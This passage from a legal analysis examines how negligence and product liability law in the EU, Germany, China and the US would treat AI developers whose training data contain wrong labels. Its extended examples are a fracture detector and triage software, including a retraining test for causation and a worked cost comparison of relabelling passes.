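- It must warn users clearly that answers may be wrong.
- It must use the technical measures that are standard in the industry to make answers reliable.

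The company had displayed warnings and used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up relevant documents before it answers. The court considered these measures sufficient.

Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explained in the provincial legal newspaper 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026) that the duty to keep out prohibited content is an obligation of result, so a single illegal answer is enough to show fault. The duty of accuracy, Cheng said, is an obligation of means, and what it requires depends on factors such as the state of the technology and the effect of the content. China's rules on training data are likewise stricter about harmful content than about accuracy.

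According to CTILS, the court measured reliability against the market average. That test is close to the common practice that Hand refused to treat as decisive. The court added a stricter requirement for services that affect life or mental health, such as medical advice. A fracture detector would fall under it, but the court did not have to say what that requirement entails.

Liang also failed on damage and causation. He said the false answer had cost him a chance to apply but produced no evidence of this, and the court found that the answer had not really affected his decision. According to Hogan Lovells, the same court did find a breach of the duty of care in a copyright case, where an AI platform had not taken the necessary measures against users who made and shared models for generating images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero.

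#### Hamburg and the pending cases

A Hamburg court was stricter in a case about the chatbot Grok, which had falsely stated on the social network X that a German association received government money. The court held that operators are liable for their chatbots' false statements when the public can see them (OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026)). The case is a limited guide to negligence because German courts can order a company to stop spreading a false statement without proof that it was careless.

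Other cases concern physical harm. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) describes a man who asked ChatGPT about his symptoms and was in intensive care hours later. Several lawsuits against OpenAI in California are being heard together. According to the National Law Review, the claimants will probably demand internal safety evaluations and records of tests in which staff tried to provoke harmful answers. Those documents may show how OpenAI dealt with known faults, including faults in its data.

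### When a broken regulation proves fault

A claimant may be able to avoid arguing about reasonable care by pointing to a law that the developer broke, which is called negligence per se in the United States. If a driver runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, the court does not ask whether a careful driver might have done the same. The law must be meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm that occurred, and the violation must have caused the injury. In some states, including California, the violation creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut by showing that it did what a careful person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

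The claimant in Winters uses this doctrine. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, the complaint relies on California law against practising medicine without a licence. That rule is fairly definite, because a person either has a licence or does not.

A duty like the one in Article 10(3) of the EU's AI Act is much less suitable for negligence per se. American courts usually refuse to apply that doctrine to statutes that merely require reasonable care, because the jury would face the same question as in an ordinary negligence case. The article's phrase "to the best extent possible" has the same problem. A US court would not apply the AI Act as binding law anyway, but a claimant could use a European data standard as evidence of which checks were available.

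#### Protective statutes in Germany

Section 823(2) of the German Civil Code makes anyone who culpably breaches a "protective statute" liable for the resulting damage. The statute must be meant to protect individuals or a particular group, not only the general public, and a private claim must fit into the overall system of liability.

The diesel scandal shows how this can work with EU rules on products. For years Germany's highest civil court held that the rules on approving new cars did not protect buyers' financial interests. In Mercedes-Benz Group (2023) the Court of Justice of the European Union held that they did, partly because the manufacturer has to give each buyer a certificate that the car meets EU law. Three months later the German court allowed buyers of cars with illegal emissions software to claim 5% to 15% of the price, even if the manufacturer had only been negligent.

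Article 10 of the AI Act has a good chance of qualifying as a protective statute under German tort law. The Act's stated aims include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and Article 10(2)(f) refers to biases likely to affect people's health and safety. But patients and job applicants receive nothing comparable to the certificate of conformity that car buyers get, and the Act leaves enforcement mainly to public authorities. A German court could also hesitate to award damages for breach of a duty worded as loosely as "to the best extent possible". The question will probably reach the Court of Justice.

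Whether a claim is available under section 823(2) would matter little to an injured patient, because section 823(1) already covers negligent injuries to the body. It matters far more to a rejected job or loan applicant, who has usually suffered only financial loss, which section 823(2) can cover but section 823(1) does not.

Fault would also become easier to prove, though perhaps not by much. German courts generally presume fault once a claimant proves the breach of a protective statute, if the statute describes the required conduct precisely enough. The presumption would add little for freedom from errors, because proving that breach already means proving that the provider did too little. It would help more with relevance and representativeness, where a data set can breach the Act despite careful work.

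### Colorado's retreat from reasonable care

Colorado came closest to writing a duty of care for AI developers into American law. Its 2024 act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It also required developers to describe how they had examined the suitability and possible biases of their data sources. The act never took effect. Its timetable changed several times, and on 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that removes the duty of care, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

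Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software that materially influences decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance. Developers must tell the companies that use the software about its known limitations and the categories of data used to train it, "to the extent known". This qualifier depends on what the developer knows, not on how hard it tried to find out. A developer that never sampled its labels has no known error rate to report, so the law gives it no reason to start checking.

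Only the attorney general can enforce these rules. Until 2030, a company that breaches them will usually get 60 days to fix the breach, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation. People can ask for inaccurate personal data used in a decision to be corrected, but not predictions or scores. Medical devices that the FDA supervises are exempt from most of the law, so it would not cover the fracture detector.

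The law creates no new right to sue, but people can still bring existing claims, and compliance with the law is not a defence to them. In discrimination cases, courts must divide responsibility between the developer and the company using the software according to their fault. Contract terms that make one of them cover the other's liability for its own discriminatory acts are void, except for uses the developer did not intend. For example, a developer that sold hiring software trained on biased records could not use a contract to make the employer cover the developer's share of the liability.

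The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI might delay it, but on 20 November *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave the January date. The attorney general's office published draft rules in October and said it would initially focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The US Chamber of Commerce objected that this promise is not binding and asked for a delay of at least 12 months (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

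### From a wrong label to an injury

Even if a court finds that a developer was careless with its data, the claimant must still prove that the carelessness caused her injury. In most countries the basic test is whether the injury would have happened anyway. One wrong label among 100,000 almost never changes a detector's result on a particular X-ray, so a developer could avoid liability by arguing, one error at a time, that the injury would have happened without it.

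But the developer's breach is usually a missing check, which might have corrected thousands of labels at once. The right comparison is therefore between the detector that the developer sold and the one it would have sold if it had done the check. Experts can approximate this by retraining the model:

1. They correct the labels that the missing check would have corrected and leave everything else unchanged.
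2. They train the model many times on the original data and many times on the corrected data. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the images, so two models trained on the same data can disagree about a difficult X-ray.
3. They show the claimant's X-ray to all the models and count how many miss the fracture.

Let *m*₀ be the share of models that miss the fracture after training on the original data, and *m*₁ the share after training on the corrected data. The probability that the check would have prevented the miss is at least

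(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / *m*₀

It is exactly this figure if the corrections never cause a model to miss a fracture it would otherwise have found. The table shows three possible results with 20 models of each kind.

| Misses, original data | Misses, corrected data | Minimum probability that the check would have prevented the miss |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 69% |
| 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 25% |
| 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

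In English and American civil cases, a claimant has to show that causation is more likely than not. The formula gives more than 50% when the corrections more than halve the rate of misses, as in the first row. American courts often ask a similar question about toxic substances: whether exposure more than doubled the risk of a disease. In the third row, the fracture was probably too faint for this kind of model to detect, whatever labels it was trained on.

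#### Limits of the experiment

The result depends heavily on which labels the experts correct. If they correct every error, they measure the effect of imperfect data rather than negligence. Automatic flagging can miss most of the bad labels, as it did in the tobacco archive, so if flagging was the only check the developer should have run, the experts should leave in the errors it would have missed. They should not know which X-ray the case is about, because they might look harder for mistakes in similar images.

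A claim over a missing sample audit is harder to resolve. The audit would have corrected only a few labels, but it might have revealed a 5% error rate. The court would have to decide what the developer would have done with that information. The developer's conduct with other products and its competitors' records could help answer this.

The experiment may also be impossible, for example if the provider has deleted the images. If the provider built the detector on a large company's general model, experts can repeat the provider's own training on X-rays, but nobody will retrain the general model for one lawsuit. Researchers can estimate the influence of individual training examples without retraining, but for large neural networks these estimates are rough.

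Retraining the detector does not show what happened after it missed the fracture. If a radiologist also examined the X-ray and would have sent the patient home whatever the software reported, the wrong labels did not cause the injury. If the radiologist relied on the software without looking properly, the patient may have a claim against the hospital as well. ArentFox Schiff warns that health care providers who "rubber stamp" AI assessments risk liability for negligence.

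The patient must also show that earlier treatment would have helped. In Gregg v Scott (2005), a British doctor had wrongly told a patient that a lump was harmless, and the resulting delay in treatment cut his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected the claim because he would probably not have recovered even with prompt treatment. French courts compensate the loss of a chance, so a patient with the result in the second row might receive part of her damages in France but would probably get nothing in England.

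### The presumption that the EU abandoned

Claimants rarely have the data, code or money for such an experiment, and the EU nearly removed the need for one. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive*, proposed in September 2022, would have set common rules of proof for fault-based claims. Courts could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If the company refused, they would have presumed the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove, according to the text reproduced by EU Monitor.

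Under Article 4, a court would also presume the causal link between the defendant's fault and the system's output if the claimant proved the fault, showed that it had probably influenced the output, and proved that the output caused the damage. For providers of high-risk systems, only certain breaches of the AI Act would count as fault, including developing a system with data sets that did not meet the quality criteria in the Act's Article 10. Henderson Chambers' *New EU liability rules on AI* (2022) notes that a defendant could avoid the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link.

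A patient could therefore have shown that the provider never sampled its labels and that the omission probably affected the detector. The provider would then have had to prove that the omission made no difference. It could have used the retraining experiment for this, and it would already have had the data and code.

The directive's presumption would have covered only the link between the fault and the output, so the patient would still have had to prove that the missed fracture led to her injury. She would also have had to prove the fault itself, as the European Parliament noted in its summary. A count of wrong labels would not have been enough to do so, so the disclosure rules might have helped her more than the presumption.

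In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would probably withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among the member states (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). It approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published it on 6 October (Council of the European Union, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals*, 2025). The EU lost both the proposal's help for claimants and a mechanism that would have brought Article 10(3) before civil courts in every member state.

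Claimants now depend on national rules of evidence, which vary widely. An American claimant can demand internal documents before trial, while a German one has much less access to the defendant's files. Claimants in China have the same problem. Zhu (2026), in *The Study on Infringement Liability for AI-Generated Incorrect Personal Information*, finds causation especially hard to prove when AI systems generate false information about people. Zhu proposes presuming fault if the defendant is responsible for processing the personal data.

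In the EU, the revised product liability rules, which do not require proof of fault, still give claimants some of the lost help. They cover physical injuries, so an injured patient can use them, but a job applicant whose only loss is the job cannot.

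## Product liability and the state-of-the-art defence

A developer can defeat a negligence claim by proving that it checked its data as carefully as a reasonable company would, but that proof helps much less under product liability law. A producer must compensate people injured by its defective product even if nobody was careless, so courts look at how the product performs rather than how it was made. For example, a company whose fracture detector misses most wrist fractures in elderly patients is liable even if experts checked every label three times. If the detector is as safe as people are entitled to expect, the company owes patients nothing even if it never checked a label, though it may face a fine under the AI Act.

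A company's effort can still affect its liability. A claimant may show a defect by relying on a breach of safety law, including the AI Act's data duty, which is partly a duty of effort. The company may also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect.

### The new European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, which would have left products first sold on that day under neither law, and the EU corrected the date in May 2026. Detectors already on sale stay under the old rules. But the directive's recitals treat a product as new after a substantial modification, including through a software update or an AI system's continuous learning. Retraining an old detector could therefore bring it under the new rules.

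The 1985 directive did not mention software, and lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new directive covers software whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and it treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It leaves out free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

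Data sets are harder to classify. Under recital 13 information is not a product, so the rules do not apply to the content of media files or e-books. But a "component" can be intangible, and recital 17 treats a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as part of the product. A firm that sold 50,000 labelled X-rays to the detector's developer could argue that the finished model contains only numbers derived from its labels. That argument seems right, so the patient would normally have to sue the provider, which could then try to recover the damages from the labelling firm under their contract. The developer of a general image model inside the detector is in a weaker position, because its model is software and plainly a component. If that model was defective and made the detector defective, the patient could claim the full amount from either the model's developer or the detector's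 provider.

The directive covers only certain kinds of harm.

| Harm | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A wrist that heals badly because the detector missed the fracture | Yes, including lost wages |
| A medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
| Private photos that faulty software deletes | Yes, if restoring them costs money |
| Damage to a machine that its owner uses only for work | No |
| A wrongly refused loan or job | No |
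| Discrimination or a privacy violation, without one of the covered harms | No |

An applicant who is refused a loan has lost only money, so the Product Liability Directive does not cover the loss. Much of the software that the AI Act lists as high-risk mainly causes this kind of harm. The directive will therefore do little to encourage better training data in those areas, and the people affected have to rely on discrimination law, data protection law or negligence.

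Injured people can recover more compensation than before. The €500 deduction for damaged property disappears, as Januschewsky explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Member states may not cap a company's liability, and companies cannot exclude it by contract.

### National laws

A directive needs national legislation to take effect between private parties, and many countries are late. Less than four months before the 9 December deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished legislating, according to Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany has since passed its law, published on 27 October. On 4 December, Januschewsky found that Austria had finished consulting on a draft but that no government bill had reached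 parliament.

A patient in a country that missed the deadline for implementing the directive cannot rely on it directly against a company. Judges must interpret the existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. They could probably treat software as a product, but they could hardly add presumptions that the national law does not contain. If the patient loses because those presumptions are missing, she may be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

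### What makes a detector defective

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured patient's own expectations do not set the standard. One missed fracture does not prove a defect, since careful radiologists also miss some, and the directive sets no acceptable error rate. A court has to compare the detector with something, perhaps an average radiologist or other detectors, and that choice may decide the case.

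In deciding whether the detector is defective, the court must consider how the company presents it, including in its marketing, and how people will foreseeably use it. If the detector's purpose is to prevent harm, as a smoke alarm's is, the court must also consider any failure to prevent that harm. The company cannot make an unsafe detector safe by warning that it makes mistakes. But selling a better version later does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective, so the company can retrain its detector on corrected labels without admitting liability for the old one.

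A court may find a product defective merely because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Every copy of a detector contains the same model, so one successful claim could make later ones much easier.

### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but she gets more help than under most national negligence rules. Once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and judges can protect trade secrets. The company may have to compile new documents from its existing records, for example a table of label errors by patients' age. If it refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes the product is defective.

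A company that never audited its labels does not trigger this sanction by failing to produce an audit, because it has none to disclose. Colorado's new law gives such companies the same perverse advantage, because it requires developers to report only what they know.

Article 10(4) of the directive partly closes the gap. A court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulties in proving them, especially because of technical complexity. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. The company can rebut this presumption, like all the others.

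It is uncertain how easily courts will apply the presumptions in the EU's new Product Liability Directive. The European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on them, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording less demanding than "excessive difficulties", but Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows this.

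The patient may not need the expensive retraining experiment that a negligence claim can require. If most of the retrained models still missed her fracture, she would probably lose in negligence, but the directive does not require her to connect the miss with any particular check. She has to show that the detector is less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this harmed her. The company can reply that a detector of the expected standard would also have missed the fracture, but it has to prove this if the court presumes the causal link.

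If a defect in the detector contributed to a patient's injury, a radiologist's carelessness does not reduce what the company owes the patient. The same applies if an attacker made the detector unsafe by planting false images in the training data. The company pays in full and may then try to recover part of the money from the others responsible.

### Whether breaching Article 10(3) proves a defect

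Under Article 10(2)(b) of the directive, the court presumes a defect if the claimant shows that the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to protect against the risk of the harm she suffered. Whether the AI Act's data duty qualifies depends on several conditions.

The duty will become mandatory, but not before August 2028 for medical devices, and the Commission may still narrow it for those devices. Until then, a claimant would have to rely on the Medical Devices Regulation, whose safety requirements already apply.

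Courts will probably accept Article 10(3) of the AI Act as a safety requirement in cases of physical injury. A company could object that the article regulates how it makes the product and not the product itself, but this objection is weak because Article 8 requires high-risk systems themselves to comply with the data rules. The company could also point out that the Act protects fundamental rights as well as safety. However, the directive requires only that the rule protect against the harm in question, and one reason for clean medical data is to prevent missed diagnoses.

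The last condition is the hardest to meet because the claimant must prove the breach. Counting the wrong labels is not enough. She must also identify a check that the provider should have made, which is nearly the same inquiry as in a negligence case, although disclosure will help her. Proving a breach is much easier if the data were unrepresentative. If the training images include almost no patients over 70, for example, she can prove it by counting the images from each age group.

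The presumption of defectiveness helps claimants least on errors and completeness in the training data, because the AI Act requires only best efforts there. Even after a claimant proves a breach, the provider can still rebut the presumption with independent tests showing that the detector is as safe as people are entitled to expect.

A more ambitious claimant could argue, without relying on the presumption, that any breach of Article 10(3) is itself a defect. Under the directive, a product is also defective if it lacks the safety "required under Union or national law". But Article 10(3) sets a standard for data, not a level of safety, and the presumption would be pointless if every breach proved a defect.

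Complying with Article 10(3) does not protect a provider from liability. The directive exempts a company if the defect results from obeying the law, but Article 10(3) does not require providers to leave wrong labels in their data.

### The development risk defence

Under Article 11(1)(e), a company is not liable if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development risk defence or sometimes the state-of-the-art defence. The second name is misleading in the EU, because the AI Act uses "state of the art" for accepted good practice, which is a lower standard.

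The Court of Justice explained the test in 1997 in Commission v United Kingdom (C-300/95), a separate case from the one on workplace safety. Under the British law implementing the 1985 directive, the defence depended on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The Commission argued that this excused any producer that took the usual precautions of its industry. The Court said the directive refers to the most advanced knowledge, not to industry practice or what the particular producer knew, but that the knowledge must have been accessible. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, gave the example of research published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a European producer might not be expected to know of.

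The Court nevertheless dismissed the case. It saw no proof that British judges would interpret their law more leniently than the directive, as shown in the passages reproduced in legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*. Recital 52 of the new directive adopts the objective test, referring to the most advanced accessible knowledge rather than what the company actually knew.

A provider could therefore comply with Article 10(3) and still have no defence. A new method for finding mislabelled fractures is relevant to the defence as soon as it is accessible, even if it is not yet accepted practice. Cost is irrelevant, because the test is only whether anyone could have discovered the defect.

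#### Updates after sale

Manufacturers also have a defence if the defect arose after the product left their control, but a software company often keeps control through updates. Under Article 11(2), it cannot use this defence if the defect comes from its own update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The rule on missing updates applies only if the company is able to supply them, and the company is not responsible if a hospital fails to install one.

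This exception does not formally limit the development risk defence, but Article 11(1)(e) has its own time rule, which looks at what was known at the moment of sale "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". Suppose a company sells a fracture detector in 2027, researchers discover in 2029 that detectors trained on that kind of data miss certain fractures, and the detector misses one in 2030. The company could argue that the word "or" lets it choose the earlier date. Recital 52 refers only to the period of control, which suggests that the company must show that the defect stayed undiscoverable throughout. This reading is better because a company that can still correct its product has no good reason to ignore new research.

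#### National exceptions

The directive lets countries remove the defence. They may keep existing exceptions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026, or add new ones for specific product categories if the public interest justifies them. Finland continues to exclude the defence, Reed Smith reports. Hungary restricts it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A company whose product had an undiscoverable defect could therefore owe compensation in Finland but not in Germany. Any country could also propose an exception for medical AI, though it would have to wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion.

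### Known errors that nobody can locate

Every competent developer knows that a large data set contains wrong labels, but it may not know which labels are wrong. The defence could depend on whether a company that knows only that such errors exist has "discovered" a defect. Courts have considered similar problems with blood and glass bottles.

#### Infected blood

*A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), heard in the Queen's Bench Division, concerned 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions in England and Wales. Doctors had known of the risk since the 1970s, according to *Comparison of Civil Liability for Defective Products*, but screening for the virus began only in September 1991. For much of the time before that, nobody could tell which donations were infected.

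The blood authorities argued that the public could expect only that they had taken all reasonably available precautions, not that every bag would be clean. This argument would have turned the test for a defect into a duty of effort much like the one in Article 10(3). Mr Justice Burton rejected it because the directive was meant to spare injured people an investigation into the producer's precautions. It therefore did not matter whether the authorities could have avoided the infection. Patients had not been warned of the risk and were entitled to expect clean blood.

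The authorities also relied on the development risk defence. Burton held that the defence no longer applies once the general risk is known or should be known from accessible information, even if the producer cannot find the defect in a particular item. A producer that knowingly continues to supply products with that risk must accept responsibility for the injuries, for example by insuring itself.

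An Amsterdam court had reached a different result in 1999, in the case of a patient who caught HIV from a transfusion. It considered the blood defective but accepted the defence because the available test could not detect such a recent infection. English judges have since moved away from part of Burton's reasoning. In Wilkes v DePuy (2016) and Gee v DePuy (2018), both about artificial hips, they held that whether a risk was avoidable can be relevant to whether a product is defective. They did not have to decide whether the defence covers a known risk, so Burton's judgment remains the leading English view on that question.

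#### The exploding bottle

On 27 June 1990 a nine-year-old German girl fetched two bottles of sparkling water from the cellar. One exploded as she picked it up and severely injured her eyes. BIICL's case summary, *Bundesgerichtsgof, 9/5/1995*, reports that the company refilled used bottles and that staff inspected them by eye while they were still in their crates.

Germany's highest civil court, the BGH (1995), held that the development risk defence can apply only to design defects, which affect every item, and not to manufacturing defects, which affect some items by accident. The danger of damaged bottles was well known, so it made no difference whether anyone could have found the crack in the bottle at issue. The court also discussed the company's duty to check its bottles and keep the results. A company that neglects this duty may have to prove that the damage happened after the bottle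 left its hands. A developer without records of its label checks could face a similar problem when it claims that an error came from somebody else.

#### Applying the cases to labels

The simplest argument against the defence is that wrong labels are like infected blood donations. Researchers have measured label errors in well-known data sets for years, so a developer that sells a detector trained on such data knows that some patients may be harmed. Unlike the patient, the company can spread the cost of an injury through its prices. Labels are easier to check than blood was in 1988, because an expert can look at any X-ray again. An error that a second radiologist would have spotted was discoverable, however expensive it would have been to have her review all 100,000 images.

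The company's best reply is that the product is the detector, not the data set. In the blood case, hepatitis was both the known risk and the injury. Knowledge that some labels are wrong is much vaguer, and the company could not tell from it that this detector would miss fractures near metal plates. If general knowledge that data contain errors were enough to defeat the defence, no AI company could ever use it, yet the EU kept the defence when it extended the directive to software. The German distinction also helps the company, because every copy of the detector has the same fault, which looks more like a design defect than a manufacturing defect such as a single cracked bottle.

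A court should ask about the detector's fault, not about the labels in general. But this rarely saves the company, because the defence requires that the most advanced methods could not have found the fault, and those methods include testing the detector itself. If the detector misses fractures near metal plates, testing it on enough X-rays of patients with plates would reveal this, whatever the cause. Missed hairline fractures are an even clearer case, because developers know that annotators often overlook them.

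The defence might succeed where the medical knowledge of the time was wrong. Suppose radiologists everywhere read a type of shadow as harmless, the annotators labelled it so, and researchers found years later that it indicated a fracture. Nobody could have found the errors by checking the labels, and a test set labelled by the same radiologists would have repeated them. The defence will probably fail for ordinary labelling mistakes.

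### The American position

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary by the American Law Institute that many courts follow, uses different tests for different defects. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, "even though all possible care was exercised". It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe.

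A case about wrong labels could depend on whether the court treats them as a manufacturing defect or a design defect. A claimant might argue that the developer meant every fracture to be labelled "fracture", so each wrong label departs from the design and the developer is liable even if it did its best. But a court would more likely examine the design itself, because the developer sold exactly the model it had trained and every customer received the same one. The claimant would then have to propose an alternative, such as the same detector trained on rechecked labels, and show that its cost was reasonable. The court would therefore consider effort and cost, much as it would under Judge Hand's formula.

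New Jersey courts have disagreed about whether manufacturers are liable for failing to warn of a danger that was unknown. In Beshada v Johns-Manville (1982), workers made ill by asbestos sued manufacturers that had not warned them. The state's Supreme Court rejected the defence that nobody could have known of the danger at the time. It reasoned that strict liability concerns the product, not the manufacturer's conduct, and that the companies could spread the cost better than the workers.

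Two years later, in Feldman v Lederle Laboratories, the same court limited Beshada to its own facts. A child's teeth had turned grey after treatment with an antibiotic, and the company said it could not have known of this side effect when it sold the drug. The court accepted that a manufacturer need warn only of dangers it knew or should have known about, but required the manufacturer to prove that the information was not reasonably available. Under the European defence, the company also bears the burden of proof, but it must show that the most advanced knowledge would not have revealed the defect.

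Under Feldman, a detector's developer could not excuse its failure to warn by saying it had never tested its model on elderly patients, because the information was available to anyone who ran the test.

### Wrong information as a defect

A label is information, and courts have often refused to treat false information as a defective product. Three cases show the limits of that refusal.

| Case | Wrong information | Injury | Strict liability |
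|---|---|---|---|
| Brocklesby v United States (1985) | A landing chart based on a faulty government procedure | A plane crash that killed six people | Yes |
| Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991) | An encyclopedia of mushrooms | Two readers needed liver transplants | No |
| KRONE-Verlag (C-65/20, 2021) | A newspaper column advising horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes | A toxic skin reaction | No |

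Brocklesby is the most important case for training data, because the chart maker, Jeppesen, had copied the government's procedure faithfully. The federal appeals court for the western states still held it liable for selling a defective chart, noting that it could have detected the error and had a way to ask the government to correct it. A developer that trains a detector on a hospital's diagnoses is in a similar position, since it turns someone else's records into a technical tool and profits from selling it.

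The same court decided Winter six years later. It compared a chart to a compass, which people use for its technical function, but said a book conveys ideas. It reasoned that strict liability for ideas could discourage authors and publishers, and held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. The court added that software which fails to do what it was designed to do might also count as a product.

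In KRONE-Verlag, the Court of Justice distinguished the newspaper from the advice printed in it. The advice was a service, which the 1985 directive did not cover, and it was unrelated to the newspaper's own characteristics or use. The new directive keeps this distinction by excluding information.

A fracture detector resembles the chart because doctors use it to obtain a particular result, and its errors come from the way the software works. An e-book reader that displays an inaccurate mushroom guide is not defective. An app that identifies mushrooms from photographs should count as defective if it calls a poisonous one edible, even though the user receives only a few words in both cases.

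Chatbots are harder to classify. A chatbot's answer about whether a mushroom is safe resembles a page from a book, but no author wrote it, and producing such answers is the function for which the company sells the software. KRONE-Verlag's separation between advice and the object carrying it therefore fits poorly. A company could still argue that its product is a general source of text and that the directive excludes content. In Garcia v Character Technologies (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed as far as they concerned defects in the app, not the ideas or expressions in it. A European court could draw a similar line, which would make claims over specialised medical software much stronger than claims over a general chatbot's conversation.

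## One data set judged by each test

Suppose a company sells triage software, which sorts a hospital's incoming scans so that doctors see the urgent ones first. Suppose also that it goes on sale in 2029, when the data duty already applies to medical devices, and that the Commission has not narrowed the duty. Every figure in this example is assumed, so the results show how the tests differ, not how much a real company should spend.

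### The figures

The company has 200,000 labelled scans. Experts recheck a random 2,000 of them and find 100 wrong labels, an error rate of 5% with a 95% interval of about 4% to 6%. The whole set therefore contains roughly 10,000 wrong labels. In a first pass, automated flagging picks out 12,000 suspect scans, and doctors relabel them at €10 each. The doctors find 8,000 wrong labels, so about 2,000 (1% of the set) remain. In a second pass, doctors would relabel the other 188,000 scans.

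Hospitals use the software on 100,000 patients a year. Wrong labels make it miss some urgent cases, and each missed case causes €50,000 of harm on average.

| | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | €120,000 | €1.88 million |
| Errors removed | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Cost per error removed | €15 | €940 |
| Missed urgent cases prevented per year | 60 | 5 |
| Value of the harm prevented per year | €3 million | €250,000 |

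The 5% error rate is plausible. Zhang, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images*, cite an estimate that up to 10% of manually labelled medical images may have the wrong label. The assumption that flagging finds 80% of the errors is optimistic. Such methods found at most 23% on the tobacco archive, and Penquitt, Klees and Kondermann (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, report that even the best methods miss up to 66% of the errors in data for locating objects in pictures. If flagging found fewer errors, more would remain and the second pass would be worth more.

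The number of remaining errors is the least certain figure. The audit's interval runs from 8,100 to 11,900 errors in total, so between 100 and 3,900 could be left after the first pass. If experts checked another 2,000 scans from those the software did not flag, they would probably find about 21 errors. That result would narrow the range to between 1,100 and 2,800. At €10 a scan, the new audit would cost €20,000, which is small compared with the €1.88 million that the decision concerns.

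### The first pass

In one year the first pass prevents harm worth 25 times its cost, and the harm prevented equals the cost after 4,000 patients, or about two weeks of use. Skipping the pass would be negligent under Hand's formula, and the company could not call the cost grossly disproportionate. A company that had promised a hospital only reasonable efforts would also have to do the pass, or something about as effective, because correcting none of 10,000 known errors is not a reasonable attempt. Best efforts would require the same, as would the three middle or strict readings of Article 10(3) (diligent operator, benefit limit and technical limit).

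Only the common practice reading might excuse the company. If up to 10% of the labels on medical images are wrong, a company with 5% wrong could argue that its data are already normal for the industry. It could then save €120,000, but 60 cases a year would be missed. That is a good reason to reject this reading, which also has no support in the laws compared earlier.

### The second pass

The tests diverge on the second pass, which costs about 7.5 times the harm it prevents in a year.

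| Test | Must the company do the second pass? |
|---|---|
| Hand's formula | No |
| Reasonable efforts | No |
| Best efforts | Probably not |
| Gross disproportion | No at a factor of 2 or 3, yes at 10 |
| Article 10(3), technical limit | Yes |
| Article 10(3), benefit limit | Yes, if relabelling really improves the data |
| Article 10(3), diligent operator | Probably not |

The second pass prevents harm worth €2.50 per patient, so under Hand's formula the software would have to serve 752,000 patients to justify the cost. The burden also includes doctors' time. If a doctor needs three minutes per scan, the second pass takes 9,400 hours that doctors could have spent on patients.

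#### Contracts

A contract case would depend more on what the parties had agreed than on the patients' benefit. Reasonable endeavours may require some spending but no sacrifice of commercial interests, according to the law firm CMS's *Reasonable Endeavours*, so the first pass would be enough. Under best endeavours, losing money would not by itself excuse the company from the second pass, as the Blackpool airport case shows.

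But the step has to be reasonable. If a hospital paid €500,000 for the year, few judges would expect the company to spend nearly four times that amount on one check. If a national health service paid €50 million, the company would need a reason other than cost for skipping the check.

#### Gross disproportion

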